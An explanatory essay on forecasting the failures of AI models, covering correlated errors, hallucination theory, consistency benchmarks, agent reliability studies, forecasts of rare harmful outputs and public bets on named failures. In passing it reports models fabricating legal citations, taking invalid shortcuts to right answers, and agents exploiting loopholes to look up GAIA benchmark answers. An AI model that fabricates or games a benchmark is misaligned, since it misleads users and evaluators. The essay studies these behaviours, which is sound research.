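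But mistakes are rarely independent. If a model makes 100 mistakes across 100 tasks of 100 steps each, its accuracy per step is 99%. If those mistakes are spread at random, about 37 tasks have none, but if ten difficult tasks contain ten mistakes each, 90 tasks have none. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of AI agents that use computers, failures bunched together for all 15 models. More runs either passed every check or failed at least four than would be expected if failures were independent.

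Repeated tries also show that failures are concentrated in certain tasks. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.3% of one group of tasks at least once in three tries and 75.2% all three times. If every task had been equally hard and every try independent, it would have passed only about 17% all three times. METR's horizons fit independent failures poorly too. A constant risk of failure per minute of work would make the 50% horizon 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but GPT-5's was 5.5 times as long.

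A model's success on long tasks also depends on how many of its mistakes it corrects. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps and corrects none of them, it succeeds on 37% of 100-step tasks. If it corrects half of them before they affect the result, it succeeds on 61%. If it corrects nine in ten, it succeeds on 90%, the same rate as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes.

A model can correct only the mistakes it detects. A programming error that makes a test fail is easy to find, but a miscalculated deadline in a contract produces no such signal, and every later step may rely on it. Two models with the same average accuracy per step can therefore perform very differently on long tasks, depending on which mistakes they make.

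### Repairs and harder work

Unlike a weather forecast, a published forecast that models will keep making some error can affect what it predicts. A company may respond by training its models to avoid that error, and the forecast then fails partly because people took it seriously. A narrow fix can also correct the published examples but leave similar cases broken, so whether the forecast is judged correct depends on whether the person who resolves it uses the published examples or new ones.

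Companies seldom disclose what they trained on, so it is hard to tell how much targeted repair has mattered. The closest evidence concerns models that reach right answers to science questions by invalid shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that successive versions of GPT and Gemini did this less often. So did Claude Opus up to version 4.7, but version 4.8 took more shortcuts and scored lower, so a forecast that extended the earlier Claude trend would have got the direction wrong. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models didn't consistently raise fewer false alarms when reviewing software requirements.

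A forecaster could add a condition, such as "unless a developer trains specifically on this error". But then someone has to find out whether a developer did, and the forecast may never resolve.

Users can also change the overall error rate by giving better models harder work. Suppose a model fails 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and 90% of the tasks people give it are easy. Its overall error rate is 1.9%. The next model halves both rates, so people trust it more and half of their tasks are now hard. Users then see an overall error rate of 2.75%, even though a forecast that errors would halve was right for each kind of task. No one seems to have measured how large this effect is in professional work. The mix of easy and hard cases can also shift because the models change, as when GPT-4o cited more obscure court cases than GPT-3.5 had.

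### Why training and grading reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, most of them at OpenAI, argue that fabrication has causes that better average accuracy doesn't remove. The first is in pretraining. A model that has learned to imitate text gives every possible statement a probability, so it can also serve as a test of whether a statement is valid, by accepting those above some threshold. They prove that

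$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{valid}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is how often the model generates false statements, and err<sub>valid</sub> is how often the test misjudges statements when half are valid and half are random errors. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements. δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match reality, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. Each correct birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, so the fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. A model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore generate wrong ones.

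For facts with no pattern behind them, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" links the error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, which for a well-calibrated model lower that minimum to about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million.

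The second cause is that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one may give partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for each wrong answer. A guess with an 80% chance of being right would then lose one point on average.

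The proof relies on simplifying assumptions. It assumes training data without errors, which makes the conclusion stronger because real data would produce more fabrications. It also assumes that each arbitrary fact has one correct answer, unrelated to any other, which suits birthdays better than legal reasoning. An answer counts as wrong if it contains any falsehood, however minor. The argument about grading shows what a model that maximises its score would do, but not how strongly benchmark scores shape the models that companies release.

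Explanations of why models fabricate differ. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds that fundamental limits guarantee some fabrication and that grading makes it worse. Kalai and colleagues think it is inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining, since a program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never fabricate. The disagreement is partly about definitions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, and a model that declined to answer presumably wouldn't match it either. The same paper also describes another cause, which is that human raters reward answers that agree with them. If that is a large part of the cause, changing the benchmarks won't be enough.

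The grading argument also can't explain the large swings in how often models invented legal citations. The share they invented fell about twentyfold between GPT-3.5 and early GPT-4o models, then rose about fivefold by GPT-5.1, while most benchmarks continued to reward guessing. Because that incentive hardly changed, a forecaster could reasonably use the argument to predict that some fabrication would persist until grading changed, but not to predict the rate.

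### Errors with a known cause

Sometimes an individual error is easier to forecast than an average. In 2025, when Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time, though there is only one. One known cause is that language models process text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, spells the word out first and counts reliably. Someone who knew this could have predicted that the error would last in models that answered immediately and mostly disappear in models that worked through the letters. That prediction doesn't depend on how hard the other questions in a benchmark are or on the best score so far.

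Errors that several models share may be likely to last, because they often have a common cause. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) looked at six graduate-level science questions on which four models from different companies had all given the same answer and been marked wrong. Four of the six were real errors, and each came from a shared convention or rule of thumb. For example, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. A new model that has learned the same convention will probably repeat the error.

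A forecaster has to identify the right cause, though, and similar errors can have different causes. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) gave several models identical lists to count. When OLMo and Llama models were wrong, they nearly always counted too few. A Qwen model counted every ten-item list correctly but only 5% of eleven-item lists, and its wrong answers included both overcounts and undercounts. Training it on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning didn't remove the problem. Reasoning had fixed letter counting, but a forecaster who therefore expected it to fix list counting would have been wrong about this model.

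Other causes of error are much more stable. A model without web access has no information about a court ruling issued after its training data end. Its successor's training data will include that ruling but not later ones. A forecaster can be nearly certain of this without any idea how the successor will score on legal questions overall.

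## Tests of whether failures can be forecast

A missing court ruling is an easy error to forecast because its cause is obvious. When the cause isn't obvious, as with most errors, forecasters have to look for patterns in past failures. Researchers have had some success in forecasting the rare failures of a model they already have. They have done much worse at predicting which specific mistakes the next model will make, though they can often predict correctly that it will still make some mistakes of a given broad type.

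### Easy questions, asked six times

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. The team asked each model every question six times.

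A model's single-try score is the share of its answers that are right. Its consistency score is the chance of getting 16 right answers in a row, four to each question in a group. If *c* of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

and the group's score is the product of its four chances. Suppose a model gets 23 of the 24 answers in a group right. Its single-try score is 96%, but its consistency score is only 33%, because just 5 of the 15 ways to draw four answers avoid the wrong one.

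| Model | Single try | Consistency, all questions | Consistency, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |

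The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% for consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% for consistency because nearly all its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong every time. Anyone who had seen it fail one of those questions could have forecast that it would fail again. If its errors had been scattered at random, its consistency score would have been about 70%. Weaker models had more questions that they sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

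A model's failure on one question is surprisingly weak evidence of how it will do on a close variant. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score was 80.5%, and it would have been 77.4% if its failures on the four questions in a group had been unrelated. However, different models often fail the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which drew 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions together drew only 11 out of 324. A forecaster therefore has some reason to expect a new model to fail a question that other models failed, but much less reason to expect it to fail close variants of that question.

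### Are visual errors here to stay?

Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. An AI model classified the errors, and a second model's classification gave almost the same share. Extra reasoning hardly helps with vision. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. People, unlike the models, did best on vision, so what people find hard would have been a poor guide to where models fail.

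Forecasting from this that visual errors will last would be risky. Claude Fable's consistency on vision questions doubled between versions 5.1 and 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better on vision than on reasoning and language, where it scored 88.9%, though the margins of error are wide. The 73% figure also combines all 18 models, and the two weakest produced a third of the wrong answers.

"Visual errors" is also too broad a category to forecast. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 questions, five for each of 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting separate regions or tangled loops. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% right, while three people averaged 96.1%. The models differed in which questions they got right. A mid-2026 forecast that models would still be bad at vision at the end of the year could be right on one test and wrong on another.

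### How the choice of questions affects the result

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They chose the variants in much the same way, using seven models. Because the exam leaves out easy questions that no model failed, its scores can't be read as failure rates in everyday use. The mix of questions also reflects where the team could still find failures in mid-2026, which probably raised the share of visual errors.

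This rule also includes questions that models failed by chance, like the failures in OpenBioRQ that disappeared when the same models tried again. If five models try a question four times each, with a 95% chance of getting it right on each try, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 answers is wrong. Comparing new models with the ones used to select the questions would therefore exaggerate progress. This is less of a problem for comparisons among the 18 models in the study, because 16 of them came out after the team had finished collecting questions.

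The human comparison is also limited. Four people tried each original question once, and the team kept only the questions that at least three of them solved for the exam. Their accuracy on those questions was 90.8%, below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly, so we don't know how consistent they would have been.

### Have AI agents become more reliable?

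Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. The Princeton team ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats. They used twelve measures in four categories:

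- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness is how well the agent copes with faulty tools, changed formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, such as charging the right amount, and how serious the violations are.

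The overall reliability score averages the first three. Over 24 months it improved only a little, while accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Part of this result comes from how the team defined reliability. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency is

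$$(2p - 1)^2$$

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it fails all five runs or succeeds in all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four. An agent that used to fail every time and now succeeds four times in five has therefore become less consistent by this measure, although any user would prefer it. *Humanity's First Exam* counts only repeated success as consistency. Reliability defined this way can rise faster than accuracy, as it did between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, when it rose by 24 points and single-try accuracy rose by 8.

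The formula for outcome consistency has changed. An earlier version gave zero to any task with mixed results, and the team reported scores of 30% to 75%. The Princeton tracker now lists 55% to 87%, though it also covers newer models and fixes loopholes that had let agents look up GAIA's answers. A forecaster who had extended a trend in the old scores would have had to redo the forecast with the new ones.

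The predictability results are the most relevant to forecasting failures, because an agent's confidence is in effect a forecast of its own success. Agents have become better calibrated, but an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 80% confidence every time, so its user can't tell which tasks to check. The tracker also measures how often an agent is more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed. Guessing would give 50%, and the 15 agents scored between 54% and 75%. On GAIA this measure hasn't noticeably improved, and some of the newest models do worse.

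In *New Paper*, their own account of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't expect reliability scores to reach 100% in about three years, as a straight line through the scores would. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They think agents need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering in unsupervised, high-stakes work, and they doubt that agents are on track for that. They give no deadline, so nobody can score the prediction.

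### Forecasting one model's rare failures

A test of 1,000 queries can easily miss a failure that would turn up in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to get more out of the small test. A query that produced a good answer may still have had a 1% chance of producing a bad one, and that chance can be measured. Their method has five steps:

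1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries the model will get in use.
2. For each query, estimate the probability *p* of a bad output. This usually means generating many answers, but for one specific sentence the probability can be read directly from the model.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which makes the tail easier to extend.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
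5. For a larger number of queries, *n*, set *S* to 1/*n*. Solve for the score and convert it back to a probability.

The last step gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For an invented example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a bad output and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance:

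| Number of queries | Chance of a bad output from the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) |

The team tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. Their forecasts for the worst of 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. A factor of ten is a generous margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as close if the truth were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Some misses were very large, and the average miss was a factor of about 50, though most of these probabilities were tiny. A simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared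 with 34% for the new method.

The forecasts were closer in a smaller, more realistic test, in which the team generated actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key terms. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5.

The method's main limit is that it only forecasts how the same model will handle more queries of the same sort. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change what they ask, and attackers in particular will adapt. The method also doesn't forecast the next model's failures, because that model's worst queries may be different. A law firm could generate many answers for each of 1,000 contracts and use them to estimate how badly its current model might handle the worst of 100,000. It would have to repeat the exercise when it upgraded the model.

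### Which errors carry over to another model

Across five updates of small open-weight models, Sheng and Lu found that the newer version got wrong between 2.6% and 55% of the questions the older one had answered correctly, depending on the models and the test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the range was narrower, at 25% to 29%.

Sheng and Lu also tested whether anything could predict which right answers would be lost. Of the candidates, the older model's confidence would be the most useful to a forecaster, because it is available before the new model exists. On MMLU-Pro, the older model had been less confident about a lost answer than about a kept one in 74% to 84% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. On a set of programming problems, the figure was only 44% to 64%. The MMLU-Pro result also depends on knowing which of the older model's answers were right. When Sheng and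 Lu included all its answers, the figure fell to between 53% and 59%.

Switching to another company's model doesn't reliably remove old errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on the same claims, applying simple classifiers to each model's internal activity to get its judgments. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than within a family (0.36). But both models in a cross-family pair still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs, and with another type of classifier the cross-family pairs did slightly worse than the same-family ones. The team also trained a detector to identify claims that both models had wrongly accepted. It ranked a shared error above a correct judgment 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only about 65% of the time on new ones.

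Errors that every model makes would be the safest to forecast, but whether there are any can depend on the test's format. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found some graduate-level science questions that every model got wrong when it had to write its own answer, but almost none that every model got wrong when given multiple-choice options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which used multiple choice, 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, even though the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

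Over several generations, most kinds of failure seem to disappear. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a tool that searches for questions a model gets wrong and groups them by type. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, the error rate fell from 75% to 29% and the number of groups from 16 to 5. Some weaknesses lasted through several versions. *ProbeLLM* identified these in hindsight and didn't test whether anyone could have predicted which weaknesses would last.

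### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In 2022 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, offered money for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Such a pattern, if real, would be an unusually good reason to expect a failure to last. The organisers accepted 11 tasks. One of them, hindsight neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet, and includes bad bets that happened to win. Larger models tended to judge the decision by its result.

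Most of the declines soon reversed. In November 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google began testing the tasks on PaLM, a model trained with about five times as much computation as any in the contest. In the final version of their paper, *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, performance kept falling on only four of the 11 tasks, while on six it fell and then rose again. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored about 100% on the hindsight neglect task.

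A forecaster who had extended the downward trends would have been wrong on at least six of the 11 tasks within months. The organisers concluded in 2023 that such trends predicted the performance of larger models less reliably than people had thought. Selection probably contributed to the reversals too, since the contest accepted tasks because they showed a decline in the models available at the time.

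### Predictions and bets about named failures

In 2020 Gary Marcus published questions that GPT-2 got wrong, to show that it didn't understand what it was writing. The blogger Scott Alexander later pointed out that GPT-3 got many of them right, and argued that such mistakes would keep disappearing as models got larger.

In June 2022, image generators often mixed up the parts of a complicated scene, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. That month, Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that by June 1, 2025 a model would get at least three of five such scenes right in every detail, with ten tries at each. He declared victory after three months, then withdrew the claim when readers objected that the images didn't meet the terms. He won in 2025 with images from GPT-4o.

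Alexander was right about the outcome, but the failure lasted for most of the three years, and a bet that it would last one year would have won. The terms also required little reliability. A generator that drew each scene correctly one time in ten would have had a 65% chance of getting a given scene right at least once in ten tries.

Marcus did better with broader predictions. In December 2022 he wrote that GPT-4, then unreleased, would still make foolish errors and often fabricate, and that it would still be hard to tell in advance when it would go wrong. All of this was true when GPT-4 came out three months later. But he gave no error rates, so the prediction would have held up equally well if GPT-4 had made half or twice as many errors. His questions for GPT-2 were riskier because they were specific enough to check, and later models answered many of them.

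Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, have a bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases, and another is to write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. The result on legal briefs could depend on how many someone checks. A model that invents a case in one brief out of 20 has a 77% chance of writing five briefs without inventing a case, but a 0.6% chance of writing 100.
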